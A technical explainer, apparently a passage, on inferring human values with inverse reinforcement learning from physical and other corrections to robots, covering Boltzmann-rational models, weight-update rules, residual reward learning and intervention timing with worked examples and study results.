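# Inferring human values from corrections with inverse reinforcement learning

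## What inverse reinforcement learning is and what counts as a correction

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Most of the early work used complete examples of good behaviour, such as the routes of experienced drivers. People who work beside a robot provide another kind of evidence when they correct it by pushing its arm aside, taking over the controls, or moving something out of its way. Each correction hints at what the person values, and over the past decade or so roboticists have adapted IRL to use these hints. Some AI safety researchers hope, more broadly, that machines can learn human values from human behaviour, because nobody seems able to write those values down completely.

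### From reward to behaviour and back

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table. A laptop is in the way, and the person sitting there wants the cup to stay clear of it. This example, from *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023), is enough to introduce the basic vocabulary.

The state is the situation at one instant, which here includes the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and the locations of the cup and the laptop. An action is what the robot does next, here a set of torques at the joints. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, sometimes partly at random. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task. The reward function scores how good each state or action is in itself. Many robotics papers use a cost function, which is the same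 thing with the sign reversed.

The value function gives the total reward to expect from a state onward, V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reward and value can easily differ in the same state. Just before the arm swings over the laptop, the cup is still over bare table and the reward is fine, but the value is already poor because of what comes next. Some papers on corrections use "value function" more loosely. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, for example, describes learning "value functions" that approximate the person's hidden reward.

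In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward, and an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest value. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer starts with the behaviour, usually knows how actions change the state, and looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour.

One reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is that the reward can still apply when circumstances change. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. Retracing an expert's exact path would be useless because the traffic is different every time, but the expert's reasons for driving that way still apply. Similarly, a reward for keeping away from laptops would still guide the coffee robot after someone moves the laptop, while a memorised detour would no longer work.

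The space of possible reward functions is enormous, so most methods restrict it. They describe each state by a short list of features, meaning measured aspects of the situation that may matter to the person, and they assume that the reward is a weighted sum:

R(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values for state s, often scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and θ is the list of weights, which set how much each feature counts. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its states. The robot only has to learn θ.

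For example, a whole path might have two features, its distance from the laptop and its directness, each scored from 0 to 1. A straight path over the laptop scores 0.2 for distance and 0.9 for directness; a detour scores 0.8 and 0.6. Someone with weights of 3 on distance and 1 on directness gets a reward of 1.5 from the straight path and 3.0 from the detour. Someone in a hurry, with the weights swapped, gets 2.9 and 2.6 and so prefers the straight path. The features are the same for both people, so the difference in what they want comes entirely from the weights, θ.

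People find such weights hard to state. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but do not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well", which is why they learned the weights from behaviour.

### A model of imperfect choice

To get from behaviour back to weights, an IRL method needs an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. Perfect optimality is a poor one, since people slip, get tired and settle for good enough. The usual replacement is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better options are likelier but not certain:

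P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × reward of the trajectory)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the expression by its sum over all the options gives the actual probabilities. The number β measures how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0, reward has no influence and every option is equally likely. As β grows, the person chooses the best option more often, and in the limit they always choose it. If the cautious person from the example has only the two paths to choose between, they take the detour half the time at β = 0, about 82% of the time at β = 1, and 99.8% of the time at β = 4.

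β also determines how much an observer can learn from the person's choice. Suppose the observer thinks the cautious and hurried weights are equally likely, and then sees the person take the detour. At β = 1, a hurried person would take the detour about 43% of the time, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of the cautious weights from 50% to about 66%. At β = 4, it rises to about 81%. At β = 0, it stays at 50%, because the person chooses at random whichever weights they have.

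Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for the exponential form. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average, the distribution that adds the least extra structure (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it follows if people maximise their reward exactly, but part of that reward is invisible to the observer and varies at random in a particular way. The apparent noise may therefore be error or good reasons that the observer cannot see. The formula is consistent with both, which matters a good deal when using it to infer values.

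### How the field developed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote about the idea in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a computational problem. They described the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. They also found that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, which has remained a problem for the field. To choose among these rewards, they preferred those that separate the observed policy most sharply from other policies.

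Abbeel and Ng showed that a robot can imitate an expert well despite the ambiguity. If reward is linear in features with weights θ, then the value of a policy is θ multiplied by the policy's feature expectations, meaning the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value whatever θ is. A robot that matches the expert's feature expectations will perform about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even if it never learns what that reward is. This is a strong result for imitation, but it is less reassuring for learning what a person values, because the robot can succeed at the task with the wrong weights.

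Many different mixtures of behaviour can also match the same totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the one that shows no preference beyond what the totals require. The result is the exponential model above, with β absorbed into the weights, applied to whole paths. Earlier work had applied a similar formula to one action at a time, which can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the path model gives each route a third.

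Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. On trips held back from training, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver had taken, compared with 72.4% for a method that predicted the fastest route. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model descended from this work as the largest published application of IRL. It has 360 million parameters and was trained on 110 million trips.

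In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that people will almost never manage to specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a fixed but wrong objective is dangerous. He proposes machines whose only aim is to realise human preferences, which start out uncertain about what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. He formalises this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a payoff that only the person knows. Classical IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, whereas in an assistance game the robot's presence affects what the person does, and the person may be trying to teach it. Corrections belong in the assistance game setting because they respond to something the robot is doing.

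### Corrections and other kinds of feedback

A correction is a change a person makes to what a robot is doing or about to do, because they think the result is better. The intervention is the moment when the person stops or overrides the robot, and the correction follows it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) defines corrections slightly more narrowly, as changes to the robot's ongoing motion.

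Robots have not always learned from such changes. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for physical contact, an arm behaves like a spring, yielding when pushed and then returning to its planned trajectory. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) object that this treats the push as a disturbance, when the person usually means it as a correction to the trajectory. The robot planned that trajectory as the best one under its current objective, so if the trajectory is wrong, the objective probably is too.

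Other kinds of feedback can convey the same sort of information. In a demonstration, the person guides the limp arm all the way across the table and around the laptop. In a pairwise comparison, they watch recordings of one path over the laptop and one around it, and pick the one that goes around. With a score or punishment, they let the arm finish its run over the laptop and then press a button marked −1. A correction comes in the middle of the run, when the arm drifts toward the laptop and the person pushes it a hand's breadth to the side.

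Jeon and colleagues fit demonstrations, comparisons, rewards and punishments, and corrections into one scheme by treating each as a choice among the options the person had. A demonstration is a choice from every trajectory the person could have shown, and a comparison is a choice between two. People tend to reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a punishment of −1 is better read as a preference for the expected trajectory over the actual one. In a correction, the options are all the displacements the person could have given the robot's arm at that moment, each of which would bend the planned trajectory into a different corrected one.

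The scheme also shows which preferences a correction doesn't reveal. In a small grid-world example, Jeon and colleagues find that a demonstration reveals the person's desire for the robot to reach the goal, but a correction does not, because every available correction ends at the goal. Similarly, a push away from the laptop doesn't indicate where on the table the cup should end up.

Besides pushing the arm, a person can correct it through a takeover, steering it by remote control for a while and then handing it back. Some systems apply corrections between runs. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes earlier work in which the person adjusts selected points along the trajectory, and the robot passes through them on its next run.

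A spoken instruction can also serve as a correction. "Keep away from the laptop" rules out some trajectories but leaves many open, including one in which the arm stays still. Jeon and colleagues point out that a listener can dismiss that reading, since a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

The person can also leave the robot alone and slide the laptop out of its way. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) build a method on such edits in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain why it became acceptable.

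### Why corrections are attractive and hard to read

Corrections are appealing largely because they take less effort than full demonstrations. A demonstration takes the person through the whole task, including the parts that the robot already does well. A correction comes where the robot is going wrong, can be as brief as a nudge, and can take effect at once. In user studies by Losey and colleagues, participants pushed a seven-jointed arm that had started with the wrong objective, and the arm changed how it carried out the rest of the same task. Participants preferred this arm to one that did not learn. Because the robot updates a reward and not just a path, what it learns can apply elsewhere. For example, an arm that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next.

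A correction shows the robot a better trajectory, but not necessarily the best one. Suppose the planned trajectory passes 5 centimetres from the laptop, the person would like 40, and they push the arm out to 20. One method, which *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* attributes to Zhang and Dragan, treats the push as a fragment of a demonstration and extrapolates to the full trajectory that the person had in mind. If the robot assumes that the fragment shows exactly what the person wants, it will infer that about 20 centimetres is right. A more cautious method treats the push as a comparison and infers only that 20 is better than 5. This is safer, but the robot can't infer from the comparison how much further to go. People also have good reason to stop short. The reward function of Losey and colleagues includes a penalty that grows with the square of the force that the person applies,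 so the last few centimetres may not be worth the effort.

A push can also be ambiguous because it may change several aspects of the robot's motion at once. Ngui and colleagues note that dragging an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. The person could have intended any of these changes. The problem is worse for arms with many joints, since few people can change one aspect of the motion without changing others.

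Human corrections sometimes fail to improve on the robot's action. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and took over when they saw fit. The researchers compared each human action with the one the robot would have taken, scoring both by the reward expected if everything afterwards went as well as possible. The human action scored higher in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. However, the score measured success at the task as the researchers had defined it, so a person who took a longer route for their own reasons would have counted as making a mistake.

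## How a correction changes the estimate of what a person values

When the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, the robot registers a torque at its joints. To learn from the push, it has to turn that torque into new weights fast enough to change the rest of the run. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) worked out a way to do this in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, and later work on physical corrections often starts from their method.

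The original method uses rewards. Lourenço and colleagues restate it in terms of costs, which makes the laptop example easier to follow. With costs, a positive weight on closeness to the laptop means that the person wants the trajectory to stay farther from it, and the best trajectory is the one with the lowest cost.

### From a push to a corrected trajectory

The robot starts with an estimate of the weights, θ, and plans the trajectory with the lowest cost, θ·Φ(trajectory), where Φ gives the total of each feature along the trajectory. The robot then follows this trajectory under impedance control.

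A push happens at one moment, but the cost depends on the whole trajectory. The method therefore spreads the push along the path:

corrected = planned + μA⁻¹U

U is a list with one entry per time step. The entry is the person's torque at the moment of the push and zero at every other step. The number μ sets how far a given push bends the path, and the matrix A sets how the bend spreads to neighbouring points. Suppose the path has five points and the person pushes the middle one 10 centimetres sideways. If A treats every point separately, only the middle point moves, leaving a spike in the path. If A penalises sudden changes between neighbouring points, the five points move by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 centimetres, so the start and goal stay in place.

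The corrected trajectory is a guess. The person pushed once, and the robot assumes that they wanted a smooth bend of this particular shape.

### From a likelihood to an update rule

The next step is a Boltzmann model of the push:

P(push | planned, θ) ∝ exp(−θ·Φ(corrected) − λ‖push‖²)

A push is more likely if it leads to a trajectory with high reward and takes little force. The parameter λ sets how much the force counts.

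This formula simplifies the problem considerably. Bajcsy and colleagues begin with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is θ, and each push is an observation of it. In the exact model, the person tends to choose pushes that lead to a high total reward over the rest of the task. To evaluate one push, the robot would have to solve the whole task again for every candidate θ, which would take far too long while someone is holding the arm.

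To make the problem manageable, the robot plans as if it were about to learn θ at the next time step. This separates planning from estimation, but the robot then never acts just to find out what the person wants. It keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value. It also scores whole trajectories instead of policies, which gives the formula above.

The formula still needs a normaliser, the sum over every trajectory that the person could have produced. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it with Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent near the planned trajectory with a quadratic that has a known integral. This leaves

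P ≈ exp(−θ·[Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)] − λ‖corrected − planned‖²)

The planned trajectory now stands in for all the alternatives. The last ingredient is a prior, a bell curve centred on the robot's initial weights θ₀ with variance α. The best estimate is then the θ that maximises

−θ·Σ[Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖²/2α

where the sum runs over all the pushes so far. The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't contain θ. Setting the derivative to zero and handling one push at a time gives the update rule:

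θ ← θ − α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

A feature's weight in the cost function goes up if the corrected path has less of that feature than the planned one, and down if it has more. The prior variance α is the learning rate, so each push changes the weights more when their initial values are less certain.

The approximation changes why learning stops. Under the exact likelihood, a correction no longer changes the weights once the average features they predict match the correction's features. The simplified rule changes the weights by the full amount after every correction, however well they already predicted it, so learning stops only when the person is satisfied and stops making corrections.

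Losey and colleagues measured the effect of some of these shortcuts in a simulated two-dimensional world by comparing the update rule with a slower method that keeps a full probability distribution over θ. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the normalised regret (the reward lost compared with ideal behaviour) was 0.62 for the update rule and 0.55 for the slower method. The comparison was feasible only because the slower method had just two values of θ to consider, so it provides little evidence about how the update rule performs on an arm with seven joints and many features.

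### A worked update

For example, suppose a robot evaluates paths by two features, closeness to the laptop and path length, with weights θ = (0.2, 1.0) and a learning rate of α = 0.1. The robot plans a path with feature totals of (5, 10). The person pushes it onto a path with totals of (2, 11), which is farther from the laptop but slightly longer.

The push changed the features by (−3, +1), so the new weights are (0.2, 1.0) − 0.1 × (−3, 1) = (0.5, 0.9).

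| Path | Closeness | Length | Cost with old weights | Cost with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 5 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Corrected | 2 | 11 | 11.4 | 10.9 |

Before the push, the corrected path scored 0.4 worse than the planned one. It now scores 0.6 better, so the robot chooses it. An update always shifts this gap by the learning rate α times the squared length of the feature change, here 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1.0. With α = 0.02, the shift would have been only 0.2, and the robot would have returned to its original path until the person pushed again.

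The robot searches for the path with the lowest weighted sum under the new weights, rather than simply adopting the corrected path. The path it finds may be one that nobody has shown it. For example, if there is a path with totals of (1, 11.4), its weighted sum is now 10.76, which is lower than the corrected path's. The robot can therefore go further than the person pushed it, which helps when the person stopped short to save effort.

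Replanning also saves the person work. In a simulated laptop task, Losey and colleagues compared a robot that used the update rule with one that adopted the path bent by each push as its new plan, without learning the weights. The learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections, while the other needed more pushes and effort from the person. Both robots smoothed each push along the path in the same way, so the difference came from learning the weights.

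### Testing the method with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update rule with ten people from the UC Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup and made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. Each participant attempted every task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm that used only impedance control.

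The learning arm needed significantly less force (F(1,116) = 86.29) and less interaction time (F = 75.52), and its trajectories had lower costs (F = 21.85), all with p < 0.0001. Participants rated the arms on seven-point scales where higher was better. Average ratings rose from 1.70 to 5.10 for how well the robot understood them, from 1.25 to 5.10 for how little effort it took, and from 1.80 to 4.80 for collaboration. But participants didn't find the learning arm more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

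These effects are large, but the participants weren't expressing their own preferences. The researchers couldn't observe what each person wanted, so they chose the objective, showed participants the desired trajectory, and asked them to achieve it with as little intervention as possible. The study shows that people can use pushes to communicate an objective they have clearly in mind. Each task also had only one unknown weight, so the robot never had to infer which feature a push was meant to correct.

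### When a push changes more than the person intended

In the worked example, the correction also lowered the weight on path length from 1.0 to 0.9, as if the person had grown more tolerant of long paths. They probably accepted a longer path only to avoid the laptop. This kind of error is worse when part of a correction is accidental. If someone accidentally tilts a cup while pushing it down, the update rule treats the tilt as intended, and they have to make further corrections to undo what the robot learned.

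In 2018 the same group tried a simple remedy, described in detail by Losey and colleagues, of updating the weight of only one feature per push. Ideally, the robot would compute how its best path would change if each weight changed slightly, then pick the feature whose change looks most like the push. That takes too long to compute during a run, so the robot instead scales the features to be comparable and picks the one that the push changed most.

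In the worked example, the robot updates only the weight on closeness, which changed by 3 while length changed by 1. The new weights are 0.5 on closeness and 1.0 on length. The planned path now costs 12.5 and the corrected path costs 12.0, so the robot still learns to prefer the corrected path.

To test whether updating one feature at a time helps, Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it toward their own body by mistake. On average, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature at once, and during 3.56 when it updated one feature at a time. With a simulated person who made no mistakes, the two robots performed identically.

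The study with real people had twelve participants, none of whom had used the robot before. Each tried both update rules on two tasks, one where only the height above the table was wrong and one where the angle of the cup was wrong too. The researchers told participants how the robot would interpret their corrections under each rule, but not how to teach it.

When both features were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave final weights significantly closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time was better at leaving the cup's angle alone, but it learned the height less well than the robot that updated everything (p < 0.001). This may be because a clumsy push can tilt the cup more than it lowers it, and the one-feature rule then ignores the change in height.

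Across both tasks, updating one feature at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo earlier corrections, but it had no significant effect on how long or how hard they pushed. The rule therefore seems to make teaching less frustrating when several things are wrong, but it relies on people changing one thing at a time. If someone deliberately lowers and straightens the cup in one movement, the rule updates only one of those two features.

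### Learning only the difference

A robot that someone is correcting usually does most things right. It may already hold a cup upright and reach the other side of the table, and only need to learn about the laptop. The update rule keeps what the robot has already learned because it starts from the existing reward weights. However, many robots run on a learned policy without an explicit reward, so they have no reward weights to adjust.

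One option is to estimate the person's whole reward from their corrections, but this ignores what the robot already knows and takes a lot of data. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, instead estimate only the residual reward, the difference between the person's reward and the one implicit in the robot's policy:

person's reward = robot's reward + residual reward

Their method never needs to know the robot's reward. It assumes that the existing policy is Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of each action already reflects how good the policy rates that action. The robot can then combine the old policy with the long-run value of the residual, Q:

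new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(Q)

Suppose the old policy goes over the laptop 60% of the time and around it 40% of the time. If the residual is −1 for the path over the laptop and 0 for the detour, the robot will now take the detour about 64% of the time. This calculation leaves out the temperature settings in the full version.

The method learns the residual from a person who watches the robot, takes over when they dislike what it is doing, and hands control back when satisfied. It compares the features of the person's segments with those the current policy produces in simulation, and adjusts the residual weights to reduce the difference. It then updates the policy, runs it again, and repeats this cycle until the person intervenes in less than a chosen share of time steps. The method also treats the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as good enough, because the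 person saw it and let it continue.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, where the person wanted the car to stay in the right-hand lane, and on two tasks with a real robot arm. They counted how many time steps of human control each method needed before the person intervened in less than 5% of time steps.

| Task | MEREQ | Full reward, starting from the existing policy | Full reward, starting from a random policy | Better of two imitation methods |
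|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the right-hand lane | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 | 864 |
| Pushing a bottle near its base | 423 | 564 | 879 | 450 |
| Grasping a pillow by its centre | 149 | 234 | 376 | 456 |

MEREQ clearly needed less data than inferring the full reward from scratch. Its advantage over imitation is less certain, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap on the highway and bottle tasks. Each figure comes from three trials, and a single operator supervised each task. In the tests with simulated experts, MEREQ usually needed the least data, but on the bottle task with a looser target of 15%, it needed 1,604 samples while one imitation method needed 1,290.

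The method also requires specifying in advance which features the residual may contain. On the highway, the person's reward was the robot's reward plus a term for the right-hand lane, so the robot only had to learn how much that lane mattered. The method estimates how the person's reward differs from the robot's, but gives no explicit account of what the two rewards share. This estimate is enough to adjust the existing policy, but less useful for designing another robot from scratch.

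### Learning without hand-made features

All these methods work only if someone has listed the right features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the robot's state and returns a reward. The network can represent preferences that nobody wrote down as features, but it has many parameters, and a few corrections provide very little information about them.

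To get more out of each correction, the method turns it into many comparisons. It first compares the corrected segment with the original segment that the person replaced. It then makes slightly distorted copies of the corrected segment, smoothing the distortions so that each copy is still a plausible movement, and compares the correction with those too. For each pair, the probability that the correction is better is

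P(correction better) = exp(R(correction)) / [exp(R(correction)) + exp(R(alternative))]

Training adjusts the network to maximise these probabilities. An optimiser then finds the trajectory that the network scores highest. Demonstrations go through the same process, and a person's rankings of several trajectories provide comparisons directly.

In one study, 15 people each taught a robot arm one task using four learning methods, giving six inputs per method. Mehta and Losey's method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. It had lower regret than two of the three alternatives on every task, but it beat the third, which copies the person's actions, only on the task of keeping away from the user. The other methods received different mixtures of inputs, so the study doesn't isolate the value of corrections. A simulation gives better evidence of that value because it tested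 the method with six inputs of a single kind. The method did better with corrections alone than with demonstrations or rankings alone. Mehta and Losey's explanation is that each correction responded to what the robot had just learned, whereas the demonstrations all came at the start.

A further simulation compared the network with two methods that use features. One was a coactive learner, which updates feature weights from improved trajectories much as Bajcsy and colleagues do, and the other has the person demonstrate any feature it lacks. After one demonstration and 19 corrections, the network did no better than these methods when they had all the right features, and it did worse than both at keeping a cup upright. When one feature was missing, the network beat both methods on the laptop and cup tasks, but on the third task, moving close to the table, it beat only the method that uses feature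 demonstrations. With no features available, it beat both methods on all three tasks. A good list of features is therefore still worth having, because it specifies what the robot should look for, but the network is more useful when the list is incomplete.

### What if people correct badly?

Since people often stop short or move things they meant to leave alone, an inference that required ideal corrections would rarely work.

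Losey and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the corrected trajectory is better than the planned one. This is enough to move the weights in a broadly correct direction. Write θ* for the person's true cost weights. If the correction is an improvement, then θ*·Φ(corrected) is lower than θ*·Φ(planned). It follows from the update rule that

θ*·θ(new) = θ*·θ(old) + α[θ*·Φ(planned) − θ*·Φ(corrected)]

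The bracket is positive, so the overlap between the estimated and true weights increases. Suppose the true weights in the worked example are (1.0, 1.0). The planned path then has a true cost of 15 and the corrected path 13, so the push is an improvement, and the overlap rises from 1.2 to 1.4. The overlap would rise even if a much better path existed. Individual weights can still move the wrong way, as the weight on length did when it fell to 0.9.

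The Boltzmann likelihood assumes much more, because it compares the chosen push with every other push the person could have made. Stopping at 20 centimetres is therefore also evidence about why they didn't push to 40.

Suppose the person can leave the arm alone, push it out to 20 centimetres, or push it out to 40. After subtracting effort, someone who cares a lot about the laptop gets a reward of 0, 2 or 3 from these options. Someone who cares only a little gets 0, 2 or 1, because for them the longer detour isn't worth the effort. The observer starts out thinking the two types are equally likely, then sees a push to 20 centimetres. With β = 1, the first type makes this push about 26% of the time and the second about 67% of the time. The observer now thinks there is a 72% chance that the person cares only a little.

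If the observer compares the push only with doing nothing, both types choose it 88% of the time, so the probability stays at 50%. The additional conclusion depends entirely on assuming that the person considered the longer push and that the effort term accurately reflects how hard it would have been for them. If they stopped at 20 centimetres because they were holding a phone in the other hand, the conclusion is wrong.

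The update rule avoids this mistake because Laplace's method replaced all the alternatives with the planned path. But it still assumes more than the corrected path being better than the planned one, because it uses the size of the correction. A push that changes the features twice as much moves the weights twice as far, even though knowing only that the corrected path is better leaves open whether the improvement is large or small.

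Mehta and Losey's method makes a stronger assumption, that the person prefers their correction to distorted copies of it. Some of those copies may lie slightly farther from the laptop, and someone who stopped correcting early would prefer them, but the network still learns to score them lower. Although this assumption helps the method learn from a few corrections, people are likely to violate it.

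If the correction makes things worse, the bracket in the equation is negative and the estimate moves away from the person's true weights. Some versions of the update rule, including one that Lourenço and colleagues describe, shrink the update when the robot has little confidence that its features explain the push.

### Corrections meant to teach

The models so far treat a correction as an attempt to fix what the robot is doing. In the exact model of Bajcsy and colleagues, the person chooses a push as if the robot will behave perfectly afterwards, so they have no reason to use the push to teach it. Real people may well want to teach the robot, and might push the arm much farther from the laptop than they need to so that it learns to stay away.

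There is good evidence that people do something similar when they give demonstrations. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, model a teacher who thinks about what an observer will conclude. The observer sees a trajectory and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward, assuming that the teacher is simply doing the task. The teacher anticipates this and favours trajectories that make the true reward easy to infer:

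P(show trajectory | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | trajectory)^k

The number k sets how strongly the teacher favours the most informative trajectories. The best trajectory for teaching may be longer than the best one for completing the task.

Their first experiment used a grid with three possible goals. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for showing a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one route ruled out the alternatives sooner than another. Participants showing the goal to a partner took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just trying to reach it. They took it more often even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

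In the second experiment, some coloured tiles were safe and others took away points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people demonstrating it crossed several kinds of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth between safe colours. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards more accurately from these roundabout routes than from the efficient ones, even though it modelled the person as just doing the task.

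It is less clear that a robot would benefit from exaggerated corrections in the same way, and these experiments didn't test it. Suppose the person in the worked example pushes the arm in a wide arc to emphasise avoiding the laptop, producing a path with totals of (0, 13). The update rule gives weights of (0.7, 0.7). The robot learns to stay away from the laptop, as intended, but it also learns that long detours are much more acceptable than before. To interpret the push correctly, it would have to recognise that the person was exaggerating.

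A teacher can also correct a learner by changing the data it sees. *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (Winqvist, Lourenço and colleagues, 2023) studies a teacher who knows the true parameters and alters a limited amount of the data to bring the learner's estimate closer to them. This teacher knows exactly how the learner will interpret each change, but a person pushing a robot's arm usually does not.

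## What the moment of intervention adds

The methods described so far learn mostly from the push itself. But the person has usually watched the arm for a while before pushing, and could have stopped it at any point. If they let the cup come within 40 centimetres of the laptop and then stop it at 20, they have shown that 20 is too close and that 40 was tolerable, or at least not bad enough to be worth the effort of stopping it.

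This waiting can change what the robot should conclude. Suppose it starts out thinking its supervisor is equally likely to be strict or relaxed about the laptop. At 40 centimetres, a strict person intervenes 60% of the time and a relaxed one 5% of the time. At 20 centimetres, if they haven't intervened yet, the figures are 95% and 60%. Suppose the supervisor intervenes at 20 centimetres. If the robot considers only that moment, it puts the chance that they are strict at 61%. If it also considers that they did nothing at 40 centimetres, the chance falls to 40%, because a strict person would probably have acted sooner.

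Jeon and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the kind of feedback people choose. If someone switches the robot off instead of correcting it, that choice suggests that switching it off suited their aims better.

### Turning one correction into many comparisons

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald use the moment of intervention to learn what they call the person's value function, V. The term here means the person's own evaluation of the robot's behaviour, not the expected total of future rewards. V takes a description of the robot's motion and returns a score. They fit V to pairs of behaviours, assuming the person prefers one of the two, and each correction supplies many such pairs.

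Some pairs compare the corrected trajectory with the rest of the planned trajectory, which the robot did not carry out. In the trajectory version, the score of a path is the average of V over its time steps, and the corrected path should have the higher average. This gives one comparison per correction. In the timestep version, the method stretches or shrinks both paths to 30 points and treats each corrected point as better than the planned point at the same stage. This gives 30 comparisons per correction, which preserve more detail about where the paths differ.

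Other pairs come from before the intervention, when the person was only watching. Wang and Fitzgerald try two assumptions about this period. One is that the value of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person steps in. If the cup is 50, 40, 30 and then 20 centimetres from the laptop, then V(50) > V(40) > V(30) > V(20). This ordering does not show whether the person minds closeness itself or only the spill it might cause.

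The other assumption is that value rises to a peak and then drops. For example, the arm may lift the cup neatly and move in the right direction before it veers toward the laptop. Nobody observes the peak, so the method estimates where it was and fits V to the resulting pairs. It then uses the new V to update the estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Each assumption comes in two versions, one comparing only neighbouring time steps and one comparing any two steps. If each of 100 steps is worse than the one before, the first version gives 99 pairs and the second gives 4,950. The extra pairs follow from the neighbouring ones, since every later step must be worse than every earlier one, but including them gives much more weight to comparisons between distant moments.

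The probability that the person prefers behaviour a to behaviour b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ([V(a) − V(b)] / σ)

This is a probit model. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve, which turns any number into a probability, and σ sets how noisy the preferences are. With Wang and Fitzgerald's setting of σ = 0.1, equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.1 gives 84%, and a lead of 0.2 gives 98%.

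The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so neither behaviour has to be the best one available. Adding a constant to every score also changes nothing, so V can rank behaviours but has no zero point to separate acceptable from unacceptable ones.

Learning V requires the true goal as well as the pairs. In the experiment, people supervised an arm that placed shapes in coloured holes, and most of the features that describe its motion depend on which hole is the right one. These features include the distance to the goal, how directly the arm is heading there, and how far it has strayed from the path a person might expect. The method therefore calculates the features for about 2,500 candidate goals and checks how probable the pairs are under each. Training adjusts V until the pairs look most probable under the true goal, which the researchers supply.

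### Testing the learned evaluations

The data came from 120 people supervising a robot arm with seven joints. Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 corrections that began in the first 90% of the planned trajectory, so that there was enough motion before and after the intervention. This left out about three-quarters of the 3,585 corrections in the full dataset. They used 60% of the 876 for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing.

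Nobody can observe a person's true value function, so they tested V indirectly in two ways. One was goal inference, which uses V to estimate where the person wanted the shape to go. The error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the estimated probabilities are from a target distribution, here a bell curve centred on the true goal with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. An estimate with the right shape but centred 1 centimetre from the true goal would score about 0.06, and one centred 5 centimetres away about 1.4. Spreading the probability evenly over all the candidate goals would score about 2.8.

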